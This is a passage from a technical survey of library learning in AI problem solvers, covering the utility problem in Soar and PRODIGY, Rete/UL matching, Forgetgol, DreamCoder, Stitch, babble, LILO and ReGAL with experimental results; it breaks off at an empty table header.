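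Zito-Wolf notes that Minton's results don't clearly show the speed-up growing with problem size, as one would expect if rules remove options at every step. PRODIGY also needed training problems that gradually became harder, because it learned its most useful rules from the simplest problems. It could misjudge which rules to keep, because useless rules got some of the credit for savings that other rules had produced. A later system, *COMPOSER*, therefore defines a rule's utility as the change in performance when a particular planner adopts it. A rule can then be worth keeping in one planner but not in another that already has similar rules.

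### Single rules that cost too much

A rule can take a long time to match even when the store holds very few rules. In *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990) measured Soar's matching time on eight tasks before and after it learned 3 to 14 rules, called chunks.

| Task | Reduction in number of actions | Increase in time per action | Total matching speed |
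|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Puzzle | 6.5 times | 6.7 times | about the same |
| Two Queens | 5.2 times | 17 times | 3.1 times slower |
| Grid | 13.5 times | 17 times | 1.2 times slower |
| Magic square | 6.6 times | 25 times | 4 times slower |
| Syllogisms | 11.6 times | 1.1 times | 10.3 times faster |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.2 times | 1.2 times | 5.2 times faster |
| Water jug | 9.1 times | 1.8 times | 5.2 times faster |
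| Farmer | 11.1 times | 2.2 times | 5.0 times faster |

Learning reduced the number of actions on all eight tasks, so it would have looked successful if only steps had been counted. But on the magic square, just five chunks made matching four times slower. Only the first four tasks in the table had this problem, out of several dozen in the history of the Soar project.

In the grid task, Soar has to find a route between two points on a grid where each point has four neighbours. After solving a problem with a four-step route, it learns roughly this rule: if a path of four connections leads from the current point to the goal, take its first step. To test the rule, the matcher has to find every path of four connections from the current point. It builds 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 partial matches, compared with four per step in the original search. For a ten-step route, the same kind of rule would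 need about 1.4 million.

The original search took little computation because other knowledge guided it towards the goal. Kim and Rosenbloom (1993) point out that the learned rule leaves this guidance out, which makes the rule more general but also means that matching it can involve paths the original search never tried. The matcher cannot use hints about where to look and always finds every match. In the worst case, its work grows exponentially with the number of conditions in the rule.

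### Restricting what a rule can express

Soar's design principles rule out evaluating and discarding individual rules, so Tambe and colleagues designed a restricted language in which slow-to-match rules cannot be written. In this language, an object can have only one value for each attribute. A grid point therefore has one neighbour labelled "up", one labelled "right", and so on, instead of four labelled "connected". The rule learned from a route that goes up, right, up and right then follows only that route, and needs four partial matches instead of 340.

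The new rule is also much less general. The old rule covered every destination that a four-step path can reach, and Soar would need 25 of the new rules to cover them all. Even so, matching all 25 takes only 100 partial matches.

The restriction removed the slowdowns. On the magic square, learning had increased the total run time from 13.9 to 18.7 seconds. In the restricted language, it reduced the time from 12.6 to 2.7 seconds. On the Eight Puzzle, learning had increased the time from 28.7 to 34.6 seconds. With the restriction, it reduced the time from 26.7 to 8.9 seconds, although Soar needed 86 chunks instead of 11. To get enough of these narrower rules, Tambe and colleagues ran extra, hand-picked training problems. The run times don't include this training, so they show that the rules take little time to use, but not how soon the time saved makes up for the time spent learning them.

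### Matching 100,000 rules

Even if each rule takes little time to match, a large number of them can slow a solver down. Doorenbos objected that discarding rules avoids the slowdown only by preventing a system from learning very much. He instead looked for a faster way to match rules, and tested it on seven Soar systems that each learned at least 100,000 rules.

Soar already used Rete, one of the best matching methods available. Rete stores partial matches to avoid recomputing them whenever a fact changes, and when several rules begin with the same conditions, it matches those conditions only once. Its network consists of junctions, each of which combines the partial matches so far with the facts that fit the next condition. If either input is empty, the junction cannot produce a match, but Rete still activates it whenever something arrives at the other input. The number of these wasted activations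 grew with the number of rules.

Doorenbos's version, Rete/UL, disconnects a junction from one input while its other input is empty, and reconnects it when something arrives at the empty input. With 100,000 rules, this made matching about a hundred times faster. In six of the seven systems, matching time no longer grew in proportion to the number of rules. The next table compares each system's total time on a set of test problems before and after learning.

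| System | Purpose of learning | Effect of learning with Rete | Effect of learning with Rete/UL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembler | speed | 2.0 times slower | 4.3 times faster |
| Dispatcher | speed | 1.4 times slower | 3.4 times faster |
| Merle | speed | 10.6 times slower | 1.5 times faster |
| Sched | speed | 16 times slower | 1.3 times faster |
| Radar | accuracy | 40 times slower | 4.7 times slower |
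| SCA-Fixed | accuracy | 49 times slower | 1.2 times slower |
| SCA-Random | accuracy | 40 times slower | 2.1 times slower |

With Rete/UL, learning sped up all four systems that were meant to become faster, so the utility problem in these systems had come from the matching method as much as from the rules. But the gains were modest for 100,000 rules. The largest was in Assembler, which plans the assembly of circuit boards and was tested on problems from its training set. That test suits its purpose, since a factory assembles the same board many times, but it doesn't show whether the rules help with new boards. The other three systems were tested on new problems and became 1.3 to 3.4 times faster.

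Faster matching also changes which rules are worth keeping, because under Minton's formula, rules with smaller or rarer savings can have positive utility when matching takes less time. But it doesn't guarantee that a rule will be worth keeping, since matching a single rule still takes exponential time in the worst case. Matching time also depends on which rules a system learns. SCA-Fixed and SCA-Random represent their knowledge in the same way, but SCA-Fixed always uses the same features of its examples, while SCA-Random picks them at random. Only SCA-Random's matching time kept growing with the number of rules.

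### Forgetting in program search

In program search, a stored program widens the search even if looking it up takes no time, so faster matching doesn't solve the problem. In *Forgetting to Learn Logic Programs*, Cropper (2019) tested whether a learner does better if it stops considering some of the programs it has learned.

A logic program consists of clauses such as "A is a grandparent of B if A is a parent of C and C is a parent of B". Cropper's learner, Forgetgol, builds clauses by filling templates with the names of known relations. With m templates, p names, at most j conditions per clause and n clauses, there are at most

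(m · p^(j+1))^n

possible programs. If each clause has two conditions and the program has three clauses, p appears to the ninth power. Removing half of the names then makes the space 512 times smaller, provided the solution doesn't need any of them.

Unlike OOPS, Forgetgol doesn't depend on a teacher to order its tasks. It first looks for one-clause solutions to all of them and stores those it finds. It then tries the remaining tasks with two clauses, which can use the stored programs, and so on. Before each round it decides which programs to forget. A forgotten program stays in memory, so older programs that use it still run, but new ones cannot call it directly.

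One version of Forgetgol forgets only duplicates. Another compares the expected size of the search with and without each program, estimating the chance that a future task will need the program from the share of stored clauses that use it. With ten other names and the three-clause programs described above, a one-clause program must appear in about 58% of the stored clauses to be worth keeping, close to the 54% threshold in the earlier example with ten primitives. With a thousand other names, the threshold falls to about 0.9%, because adding one name to a long list enlarges it proportionally much less. DreamCoder instead keeps a function if it makes the solutions and the library shorter to write down.

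Cropper tested Forgetgol, which keeps only some of the programs it learns, on robot-planning and Lego-building tasks. When learning from more than 10,000 tasks, it outperformed both a learner that kept every program and one that kept none.

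## DreamCoder: learning a library by compressing solutions

OOPS and Forgetgol store whole programs, whereas DreamCoder looks for parts that several of its solutions share and stores them as functions with parameters. Ellis and colleagues tested it on tasks ranging from text editing to physics. Its sorting program is the clearest known case of compounding in program search. A neural network also guides the searches, so the library accounts for only part of the improvement.

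### Wake: searching for solutions

DreamCoder works through a set of training tasks in repeated cycles. In each cycle, it searches for solutions during a wake phase and improves the library and the network during two sleep phases. The names come from the wake-sleep algorithm of Geoffrey Hinton, Peter Dayan and colleagues, in which a model alternates between interpreting real data and training on data it has generated.

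In the wake phase, the system looks for the best program ρ for each task x, using its current library L:

ρₓ = argmax over ρ of P(x | ρ) · P(ρ | L)

"Argmax" means the choice that makes the expression after it as large as possible. P(x | ρ) measures how well the program fits the task. If the task consists of example inputs and outputs, this is 1 when the program reproduces every output and 0 otherwise. P(ρ | L) is the probability of the program under the library, which is higher for shorter programs. The formula therefore picks the most probable program that reproduces every output.

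Some tasks have no single correct output. For instance, the system may receive five phone numbers and have to write a program that generates similar strings. P(x | ρ) is then the probability that the program would generate those five numbers.

The search tries programs from most to least probable, as estimated by the network, until it reaches a time limit. It keeps up to five solutions for each task. In large domains, each cycle covers only a random batch of the tasks.

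### Abstraction: choosing the library by total length

In the abstraction phase, DreamCoder looks for the library that best fits the solutions it has found:

L = argmax over L of P(L) · ∏ₓ max P(x | ρ′) · P(ρ′ | L)

The product runs over the tasks, and for each task the maximum runs over all rewritings ρ′ of the solution ρₓ. P(L) is higher for smaller libraries.

A probability of 1/2^n corresponds to a description length of n bits, so maximizing this product means minimizing the number of bits needed to write the library plus the number needed to write every solution in its shortest form.

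The total has to count both the solutions and the library. If it counted only the solutions, the best library would contain every solution as its own entry. Each solution would shrink to a single word, but the library would hold nothing that applies to a new task. Counting only the library would make an empty one the best. When both count, a function lowers the total if enough solutions use it to save more length than its definition adds.

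Ellis and colleagues illustrate this with two list tasks, doubling every number and subtracting 1 from every number. With Lisp's commands renamed for readability, the program for doubling is:

```
(recur (λ (again list)
  (if (empty? list) nil
      (join (+ (first list) (first list))
            (again (rest list))))))
```

It returns an empty list (`nil`) if the input is empty. Otherwise it doubles the first number, applies itself to the rest and joins the results. The sign λ introduces the variables of a function. The program for subtraction is the same except that it has `(- (first list) 1)` in place of the sum. Both are special cases of `map`, a function that applies any other function f to every element of a list:

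```
map = (λ (f) (recur (λ (again list)
  (if (empty? list) nil
      (join (f (first list))
            (again (rest list)))))))
```

With `map` in the library, the two solutions become `(map (λ (z) (+ z z)))` and `(map (λ (z) (- z 1)))`.

We can measure the saving in bits with a simple code. Suppose there are 13 primitives and three variable names, all equally likely, so each word takes 4 bits. Brackets, λ signs and the variables listed after λ signs add no bits. Adding `map` as a seventeenth option increases the length of each word in the solutions to 4.09 bits.

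| | Without `map` | With `map` |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 14 words, 56 bits | 4 words, 16.3 bits |
| Subtracting 1 | 13 words, 52 bits | 4 words, 16.3 bits |
| Definition of `map` | – | 12 words, 48 bits |
| Total | 108 bits | 80.7 bits |

Storing `map` saves 27 bits across the two solved tasks. If DreamCoder had solved only the doubling task, storing `map` would have raised the total from 56 to 64 bits, so it would not have stored the function. Each further task of this kind increases the saving. Adding 1 to every number, for example, takes 13 words without `map` and four with it. If we ignore the rules about which words fit together, that leaves about 84,000 candidates of the solution's length instead of 4.5 million billion.

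This test also penalizes useless functions, because their definitions enlarge the library and they widen the search. Unlike the example, DreamCoder's actual score uses a separate learned probability for each function, multiplies the size of the library by an adjustable weight, and adds a fixed penalty per function.

However, the test measures reuse only in solutions that already exist. The functions it favours will help with later tasks only if those tasks resemble the earlier ones.

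### Rewriting programs to expose shared parts

Neither of the two original programs contains `map` as a separate piece, so DreamCoder has to rewrite them before it can extract `map`. It does this by reversing the step that evaluates a function call. For example, calling the function "add z to z" with the number 5 produces 5 + 5, so DreamCoder can turn 5 + 5 back into a call of that function.

Two such reverse steps expose `map`. In the doubling program, the first replaces `(+ (first list) (first list))` with a call of `(λ (z) (+ z z))` on `(first list)`. The second replaces this function with a parameter `f` and passes the function in as an argument. The same steps turn the subtraction program into a call with `(λ (z) (- z 1))` as its argument. What remains is the same in both programs and is the definition of `map`.

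These two steps are hard to find among all the others. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) mentions an odd rewriting of even 1 + 1, in which the plus sign is the argument and the function means "apply x to 1 and 1". DreamCoder allows up to three reverse steps, which gives each of the two list programs about 10^14 rewritings.

DreamCoder stores the rewritten programs in a version space, a structure that represents many programs at once by recording the alternatives for each part. In 5 + 5, each 5 can stay as it is or become a variable x that stands for 5, which gives four rewritings. A version space records a single sum with the choice "5 or x" on each side. Each additional independent choice doubles the number of programs but adds little to the structure's size, so 47 such choices would be enough to represent 10^14 programs.

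In practice the choices depend on each other. A parameter must stand for the same thing wherever it appears in a function, so the structure needs separate entries for the different things it could stand for. Two further measures keep it small:

- It stores identical parts only once, however many programs contain them.
- It records which parts are equivalent and combines them afterwards. Turning (1 + 1) × (5 + 5) into double(1) × double(5) takes two reverse steps, but only one in each bracket, so DreamCoder can find this version even with a limit of one step.

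Together, these measures fit the 10^14 rewritings into about a million nodes. DreamCoder calculates this structure in minutes, while Ellis and colleagues estimate that listing and searching the programs one by one would take centuries. The structure grows polynomially with program length but exponentially with the number of reverse steps. Ellis and colleagues report that limiting the reverse steps to three did not hurt performance.

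For any candidate function, DreamCoder can then extract the shortest version of each solution from the structure. It adds the function that reduces the total length most, and repeats until no candidate reduces it further. Comparing every candidate with every program proved too slow, so DreamCoder shortlists candidates first. Abstraction still takes a lot of computation, a problem that the later systems Stitch and LILO address.

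### Dreaming: training a network to guide the search

In the dreaming phase, DreamCoder trains its neural network:

train Q(ρ | x) ≈ P(ρ | x, L), with x from the training tasks or from L

Q(ρ | x) is the probability the network assigns to program ρ given the examples for task x. The aim is to bring Q(ρ | x) close to P(ρ | x, L), the probability that ρ is the right program given the task and the library.

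Half of the training data are replays, which are tasks the system has solved, paired with their solutions. The other half are dreams. To make one, DreamCoder combines library functions into a random program and runs it to produce a new task. It then looks for the most probable program that solves this task and trains the network to predict it. A typical training set has only 100 to 200 tasks, too few for a large network, but DreamCoder can generate an unlimited number of dreams.

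DreamCoder trains the network on the most probable solutions rather than the random programs, because the random programs often contain pointless steps. Ellis and colleagues compared both approaches on small sums. When the network learned to predict the random programs, 32% of the programs it proposed added zero to something, compared with 2.5% when it learned to predict the most probable solutions. These figures come from a single run, but they show how a network can narrow a search by ruling out redundant ways of writing the same thing.

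The network runs only once per task. It produces a table with the probability of each function in each position, such as the second argument of a division. The search looks up probabilities in this table, so it can test programs as fast as it would without a network.

The library and the network improve each other. When the system learns to draw, its first dreams are mostly single lines. Once the library contains polygons and spirals, the dreams combine them into complex figures, which are better training data for the network. The network then solves more tasks in the next wake phase, which provides more solutions to compress.

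### Exploration-Compression and EC2

DreamCoder grew out of two earlier systems. *Bootstrap Learning via Modular Concept Discovery* (Dechter, Malmaud and colleagues, 2013) introduced Exploration-Compression (EC). In each round, EC tests a fixed number of the most probable programs, then compresses the successful ones. It has no neural network, does not rewrite programs, and measures length by counting distinct parts. If the tasks are to produce 16, 25, 36 and so on, writing 4 × 4 takes four distinct parts and each further product adds three. With a squaring function, the first solution takes seven parts and each further one adds two, so the total is smaller from the fifth task on. *Library Learning for Neurally-Guided Bayesian Program Induction* (Ellis, Morales and colleagues, 2018) presented EC2, which added the neural network. EC2 can also store fragments with gaps that become parameters,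 but only if the fragments already appear in the solutions. DreamCoder mainly added the rewriting of programs and the new way of training on dreams.

### Results

| Domain | Tasks | Share solved after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Text editing | 128 for training, 108 for testing | 79.6% of test tasks |
| LOGO drawing | 160, half for testing | nearly 100% of test tasks |
| Tower building | 107, half for testing | nearly 100% of test tasks |
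| Physics | 60 laws and identities | 93.3% in the best run, 84.3% on average |
| Lists from bare recursion | 20 | all |

In text editing, DreamCoder is given a few examples, such as "Alan Turing" becoming "A.T.", and must write a program that makes the same change to other names. Ellis and colleagues trained it on automatically generated tasks and tested it on 108 problems from a 2017 program synthesis competition. With ten minutes per problem, it solved 4 (3.7%) before learning and 86 (79.6%) afterwards.

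The average search time for solved problems fell from 235 seconds, over four problems, to 40 seconds, over 86. Because these averages cover different sets of problems, the number solved is much better evidence of the improvement. The best program in the competition solved 82.4% of the problems with an hour and eight processors for each, and DreamCoder solved 84.3% with the same resources. DreamCoder also used one library for all the problems, while the competition provided a hand-made set of functions for each.

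In the drawing tasks, DreamCoder is given a picture and writes a program to draw it in the style of LOGO, a language that moves a pen across a page. In the tower tasks, it plans how a simulated hand should stack blocks. The drawing library came to include polygons, circles and spirals, as well as a function that repeats any drawing around a centre. The tower library included arches, staircases and bridges.

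No alternative in the 2020 comparison solved more than 60% of the test tasks in either domain. For the 2021 version of their paper, Ellis and colleagues modified EC2 to work on random batches of tasks, as DreamCoder does. They describe DreamCoder's advantage over the modified EC2 on drawings and towers as modest, so much of the lead over the other alternatives did not depend on rewriting programs.

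For the physics tasks, DreamCoder started with arithmetic and general list functions, and received numerical data that obeyed each law. Within eight cycles it learned to add vectors and calculate their lengths and inner products. It then built a general form of the inverse-square law, which it used for Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. DreamCoder solved the often-quoted 93% of tasks in the best of five runs. EC2 solved 86.6% in the best of three runs and 81.1% on average, only three points below DreamCoder's average. There were no separate test tasks, so these results show that DreamCoder could find the laws, but not that its library would help with new ones.

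In the last experiment in the table, DreamCoder started with twelve basic operations from 1959 Lisp and a general way to write recursive functions. It solved all 20 of the introductory programming exercises it was given in about five days on 64 processors. It first invented `fold`, which combines the elements of a list into one result, and then `unfold`, which builds a list from a starting value. It defined its other recursive functions, including `map`, in terms of these two.

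### From filter to sorting

The sorting program described earlier came from a separate set of 109 training tasks about lists. DreamCoder first learned `filter`, which keeps the elements of a list that pass a test, then functions for the largest and the nth largest number, and finally sorting, each built on the one before.

Each step is short if the library already contains the previous ones. For example, in a list without repeats, the nth largest number is the largest of those that have at least n − 1 numbers greater than them. A program can find it by calling `filter` twice and the maximum function once.

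This is compounding in the strict sense, with three transfers in a row, compared with a single one in the OOPS experiment.

The size of the gain is harder to establish. The estimate of 10^72 years is for finding this particular sorting program by brute-force search. A search without the library could stop at any shorter program that sorts, so the estimate is an upper limit on the time needed. The network also guided DreamCoder's own search, which came after six cycles of learning on the other tasks.

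Dechter and colleagues tested more directly whether easy solutions make harder ones possible. They gave EC 1,000 polynomials, from constants to quadratics, with coefficients from 0 to 9, and it had to find a formula for each. With its largest search budget, EC solved nearly all of them. It did as well when they removed either the constant functions or the linear ones. When they removed both, the share of quadratics it solved dropped sharply. That share dropped again when they kept only quadratics with no zero coefficients, and fell to zero when every coefficient had to be at least 2, because the first search found no solutions.

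The remaining quadratics were no harder than before, but EC solved fewer of them because it had lost the easier tasks from which it had built the necessary functions. It could do without either kind of easy task as long as it had the other.

### How much the library contributed

Dechter and colleagues also compared EC with a plain search that tested the same total number of programs. EC tested 10,000 programs in each of 15 rounds. The plain search tested the 150,000 most probable programs in the original language and solved only 27 of the 1,000 polynomial tasks. EC has no neural network, so the difference must come from its stored functions and the probabilities it learned for them.

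Ellis and colleagues measured how much the library and the network each contributed to EC2. The table shows the share of test tasks that each version solved. In the curve-fitting tasks, the system must find a formula for a set of points.

| Version of EC2 | Lists | Text editing | Curve fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 37% | 4% | 37% |
| New probabilities for the primitives only | 62% | 0% | 38% |
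| Network only | 35% | 33% | 38% |
| Library of complete expressions only | 71% | 30% | 62% |
| Library with parameters only | 79% | 43% | 75% |
| Library and network | 94% | 74% | 84% |

On lists and curve fitting, the library accounts for most of the gain. The library alone adds 42 percentage points on lists and 38 on curve fitting, while the network alone adds nothing on lists and one point on curve fitting. When the network is combined with the library, it adds another 15 points on lists and 9 on curve fitting. In text editing, the two contribute more equally: the library alone adds 39 points, the network alone adds 29, and both together add 70.

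The second row shows that part of the library's contribution comes from new probabilities for the primitives, which EC2 learns along with the new functions. On lists, these probabilities alone raised the share from 37% to 62%, which is more than half of the gain from the library. OOPS transferred its experience to the Towers of Hanoi in the same way, by making useful instructions more probable. In the other two domains, the new probabilities alone achieved almost nothing, so the stored functions were essential there.

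Ellis and colleagues ran similar ablations on DreamCoder. On drawings and towers, the full system solved nearly 100% of the test tasks, while the versions without a library or without a network each solved at most 60%. Removing either part therefore lowered the solve rate by at least about 40 percentage points. The two drops can't be added to get the parts' combined contribution, because many tasks need both.

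Ellis and colleagues also built two baselines that store every solution whole, one with a network and one without. These are closer to OOPS, since they memorise programs without looking for shared parts. They report that DreamCoder solved more test tasks than the alternatives across the domains. The benefit therefore depends partly on what the solver stores. A memorised program for doubling a list helps only with tasks that require that step, while `map` helps with any task that applies the same operation to every element.

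Extra search time did not make up for a missing library either. One baseline searched for up to 24 hours per task and tested up to 400 million programs. If each search ran on one processor, the 80 drawings in the test set took up to 80 processor-days. DreamCoder used a similar amount of computation for training, which usually took about a day on 20 to 100 processors. After training, it solved test tasks in 54 seconds on average, with a median of 15 seconds.

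The experiment with bare recursion gives the clearest evidence that rewriting programs helps, because it used no network. Ellis and colleagues ran EC2's simpler library-learning method on the same 20 exercises. It learned 14 functions, compared with DreamCoder's 11, but they were less general, and the method could not solve the harder exercises that combine two lists. Rewriting also helped more on the larger set of list tasks than in any other domain.

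### Depth of the library and tasks solved

Some of the functions DreamCoder learns call other learned functions, so its library has layers. Across domains, runs and cycles, the number of layers, or depth, correlates with the share of test tasks solved (r = 0.79). Library size also correlates with this share, but less strongly.

Deeper libraries may well help to solve more tasks, as the sorting example suggests. But the correlation would also appear if depth were only a by-product of success, since a system that solves more tasks has more solutions to compress and so more opportunities to add layers. Depth and success also both increase over the cycles of a run. The network increases both too, because versions with a network end up with deeper libraries and solve more tasks at any given depth. The ablations remove the whole library, so they don't show how much the layers contribute. Measuring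 that would require limiting the library's depth and leaving everything else unchanged.

### Where the learning curves flatten

Ellis and colleagues ran DreamCoder for 20 cycles in most domains. It stopped improving on lists and text editing after about ten. Improvement can stop because every task has been solved, or because the search can't find solutions to the remaining ones.

DreamCoder solved almost all of the drawing and tower tasks, so these experiments cannot show whether harder tasks would have led to further growth. The same is true of the 20 exercises in which it started from bare recursion.

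More search helped DreamCoder a little in text editing. With an hour and eight processors instead of ten minutes, it solved 91 problems rather than 86. The training tasks may explain some of the 17 it still couldn't solve. EC2 had solved all 109 of its training tasks in this domain after three rounds, yet it failed on about a quarter of the test problems. Once a system has solved every training task, it finds no new kinds of solution to compress, even if some test problems need other functions.

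In other cases, the search was clearly the limiting factor. In the physics experiment, an average of nine or ten laws were still unsolved after eight cycles. EC2's curves flattened at a lower level without its network. On the polynomial tasks, EC levelled off closer to 100% when it could test more programs in each round.

Dechter and colleagues describe another cause. They had EC build all 272 logical functions of up to three inputs from a single type of logic gate. Most of its ten runs got stuck at around 50%, while several found better libraries and went further. The tasks and the budget were the same, so the unsuccessful runs must have learned functions that steered the search away from the remaining solutions. EC explores only programs that resemble the solutions it has already found. If the remaining tasks need different programs, the library makes those programs less likely, and further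 rounds don't help. DreamCoder faces the same risk because it also mostly searches combinations of functions that worked before.

### What people supplied

Unlike OOPS, DreamCoder does not need a teacher to put its tasks in order. It tries random batches and solves what it can. But people still have to provide a suitable set of tasks, usually 100 to 200 for each domain. Some must be easy enough to solve with the original primitives, and the functions that solve the easy tasks must also be useful for the hard ones. Ellis and colleagues point out that a set of easy list tasks and hard graph tasks would not work. In the EC2 paper, they ask whether collecting such tasks is any easier than writing a library by hand. They expect people to keep writing some libraries themselves, especially in well-understood areas such as text editing.

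DreamCoder invents tasks in every dreaming phase, but it uses them only to train the network. The library grows only from solutions to tasks that people provided. Ellis and colleagues say an important next step is a system that can set itself useful problems, which was the aim of PowerPlay.

People also chose the primitives. For most list tasks, DreamCoder started with `map` and `fold`, and even with tests for prime and square numbers. For drawing, it had loops, a pen and arithmetic on angles. People also chose the type of network for each domain, such as one designed for images in the drawing tasks.

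When DreamCoder was given recursion but not `map` and `fold`, it took about a year of processor time to solve 20 introductory exercises, several times what it usually needed for a whole domain. Ellis and colleagues therefore suggest that future systems start with richer resources, such as the standard libraries of modern programming languages. Even then, a system would have to learn more than functions. Human programmers also design new data types and ways of organising a program, and Ellis and colleagues consider learning these a major open problem.

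## After DreamCoder: faster compression and language models that write the programs

DreamCoder needed a lot of computation both to find functions worth storing and to find programs that solve its tasks. Stitch and babble find functions ten to ten thousand times faster than DreamCoder did. LILO and ReGAL use language models, which can write many of the programs without a long search. But a language model has already learned many useful functions in training, so it may gain less from a library than an exhaustive search does.

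### Stitch: building a function piece by piece

The tool that Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, call Stitch skips the rewriting that DreamCoder uses to expose shared functions. It builds each candidate function piece by piece and checks at every step where the candidate fits in the existing programs. Their example has three small programs, shown here without the outermost λ signs:

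```
+ 3 (* (+ 2 4) 2)
map (λx. + 3 (* 4 (+ 3 x))) xs
* 2 (+ 3 (* x (+ 2 1)))
```

A good function captures many symbols and fits in many places. For functions that fit in at least two places, multiplying these two numbers gives a rough score. Stitch's exact score also subtracts the length of the function's definition. Greek letters stand for parameters.

| Function | Symbols captured | Places | Score |
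|---|---|---|---|
| `(+ 3 α)` | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| `(+ 3 (* α β))` | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| `(+ 3 (* α (+ β γ)))` | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Stitch finds the best function by filling gaps in a template. The template `(+ 3 ??)`, where `??` is a gap, matches four expressions, which have 7, 7, 3 and 7 symbols. Filling the gap can't make the template match any new expressions, and a function can't capture more symbols from an expression than it contains. So no function built from this template can score above 24, the sum of the four lengths.

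The template `(+ 2 ??)` fits only `(+ 2 4)` and `(+ 2 1)`, so its upper bound is 6. Once Stitch has found a function that scores 9, it can discard every function starting with `+ 2` without examining them. It also discards functions in which a parameter has the same value everywhere, because writing that value into the definition is shorter.

Bowers and colleagues tested these rules on eight sets of 250 programs for drawings and block towers. Without the upper bound, Stitch examined 12 to 208 times as many candidates. Without the rule about parameters, it ran out of memory on five of the eight.

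On DreamCoder's own tasks, Stitch found a function in tens of milliseconds, 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder, even though Stitch used one processor thread and DreamCoder used eight processors. Stitch also needed less than a hundredth of the memory. Its libraries usually compressed the programs at least as well as DreamCoder's, except on some of the list tasks.

On the eight larger sets, DreamCoder found no functions in hours of running with 256 GB of memory. Stitch processed each set in 0.2 to 77 seconds, using less than 700 MB. Its functions also shortened programs it had not learned from, by factors of 2.6 to 11.6. For seven of the eight sets, this compression was within 4% of that on the training programs.

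Stitch alone misses some functions that appear only after rewriting, such as `filter`. Bowers and colleagues therefore combined a slower version of Stitch with a single step of DreamCoder's rewriting and DreamCoder's way of scoring functions. The combination found five standard list functions, including `map`, `fold` and `filter`, in 51 minutes, while DreamCoder needed four rewriting steps and about two and a half days.

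### babble: using equations between programs

The expressions 2 + 1 and 1 + 3 can both use a function that adds 1, but a system that only compares symbols will miss this because the 1 is in a different position in each. *babble* (Cao, Kunkel and colleagues, 2022) lets people supply equations such as x + y = y + x, which states that order doesn't matter in addition.

For example, a set of drawings might contain a hexagon and an octagon twice the size. In simplified form, the programs are `repeat(side(6), 6)` and `scale(repeat(side(8), 8), 2)`. If babble is given the rule that scaling a figure by 1 leaves it unchanged, it can also write the hexagon as `scale(repeat(side(6), 6), 1)`. It then compares the two programs from the outside in, keeps what they share and puts a parameter wherever they differ. The result is `scale(repeat(side(X), X), Y)`, which draws a regular polygon with any number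 of sides at any size.

An equation can often be applied repeatedly, so a program may have infinitely many equivalent versions. babble stores them in an e-graph, which groups equivalent parts and shares them between versions, much like DreamCoder's version space. It searches the e-graph directly for common patterns, without listing the versions.

Without equations, tidier code can be harder to compress. One small set of polygon-drawing programs contained unnecessary steps that scaled a figure by 1. A method that only compares symbols compressed these programs from 208 symbols to 72. Removing the unnecessary steps shortened the programs to 196 symbols, but the same method could then compress them only to 81. Using the equation that scaling a figure by 1 leaves it unchanged, babble compressed the shortened programs to 72 as well.

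On DreamCoder's tasks, babble compressed programs better than DreamCoder in a tenth to a hundredth of the time. On four large sets of drawings, adding equations improved its compression by 12% to 35%. People had to write 7 to 17 equations for each set.

### LILO: a language model proposes the programs

Stitch and babble need existing programs to compress. Finding those programs took most of DreamCoder's time, and *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) puts DreamCoder's total for a single domain at over two months of processor time. The LILO system uses a language model for much of this search.

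In each round, LILO prompts the language model with the functions in the library, some solved tasks with their solutions, and a plain-language description of the new task. The model writes up to 16 programs per task. An exhaustive search guided by a neural network, like DreamCoder's, then looks for more solutions. Stitch compresses all the solutions found so far, and a language model gives each new function a name and a short description. Because Stitch takes only seconds, LILO can rebuild the library from the primitives in every round and drop functions that no longer help.

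Grand and colleagues used Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, to write programs and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to name functions. They tested LILO on editing text, answering questions about scenes of simple objects, and drawing with LOGO. The table shows the average share of test tasks solved over three runs.

| Method | Text editing | Scene questions | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no library | 76.1% | 88.7% | 32.1% |
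| Language model, unnamed functions | 53.2% | 85.8% | 21.0% |
| Language model, named functions | 62.9% | 88.0% | 21.0% |
| Language model and search, no library | 76.6% | 96.4% | 37.8% |
| Full LILO | 77.1% | 96.8% | 49.0% |
| Search alone, primitives only | 22.0% | 29.1% | 0.9% |
| Search alone, LILO's library | 64.3% | 92.6% | 41.1% |

The language model performed worse in all three domains when it was given Stitch's functions. Stitch gives its functions numbered names, such as `fn_42`, and Grand and colleagues suspect that these names hide what the code does. In text editing, `fn_42` matches any of the letters a, e, i, o and u. The model named it `vowel_regex`, and a later function for consonants refers to it by that name.

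Naming the functions raised the score by 9.7 percentage points in text editing and 2.3 in scene questions, but made no difference in drawing, where the names were less helpful. Two functions that draw polygons were named for how they loop and turn instead of what they draw, and some descriptions were wrong. Even with names, the model scored no higher in any domain than it did without a library.

The full system also includes exhaustive search, so the ​right comparison is with the version that has both the model and search but no library. In that comparison, the library adds less than one point in text editing and scene questions. It adds 11 points in drawing, but LILO's drawing scores had a standard deviation of 22 points over the three runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

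Exhaustive search without help from language gained far more from LILO's library, solving 64% of the text-editing tasks with it, compared with 22% with the primitives. It also did better with LILO's library than with DreamCoder's in all three domains. Such a search has to find every symbol of a vowel test by trial and error, while a language model has already learned what a vowel is from its training text.

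The model without a library could still reuse its earlier work, because its prompt contained solutions to previous tasks. Grand and colleagues describe this as a form of library learning without compression, and this report calls it soft reuse. Their test therefore shows that compressed functions helped little when the prompt already contained old solutions in full, but it doesn't show that experience was useless to the model.

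### ReGAL: turning existing programs into shared helpers

LILO works in a Lisp-like language that is rare in language models' training data. *ReGAL* (Stengel-Eskin, Prasad and Bansal, 2024) uses Python and has the language model do the compression as well. It starts with up to 200 existing programs per domain, some written by a language model. It groups programs for similar tasks and sorts the groups from easy to hard. GPT-3.5 then rewrites the programs in each group to use shared helper functions.

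ReGAL runs each rewritten program and keeps the program's helpers only if the result is the same as before. If a program fails, ReGAL gives GPT-3.5 the error message and lets it try again. GPT-3.5 also revises the helpers from time to time, and ReGAL removes those that still fail most of their tests.

The library is tested by having a language model write programs for new tasks with ten worked examples in its prompt. The examples are all original programs when the model works without the library, but with the library some of them use its helpers, and the prompt also lists up to 20 relevant helpers.

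| Tasks | CodeLlama-13B without helpers | With helpers | GPT-3.5 without helpers | With helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
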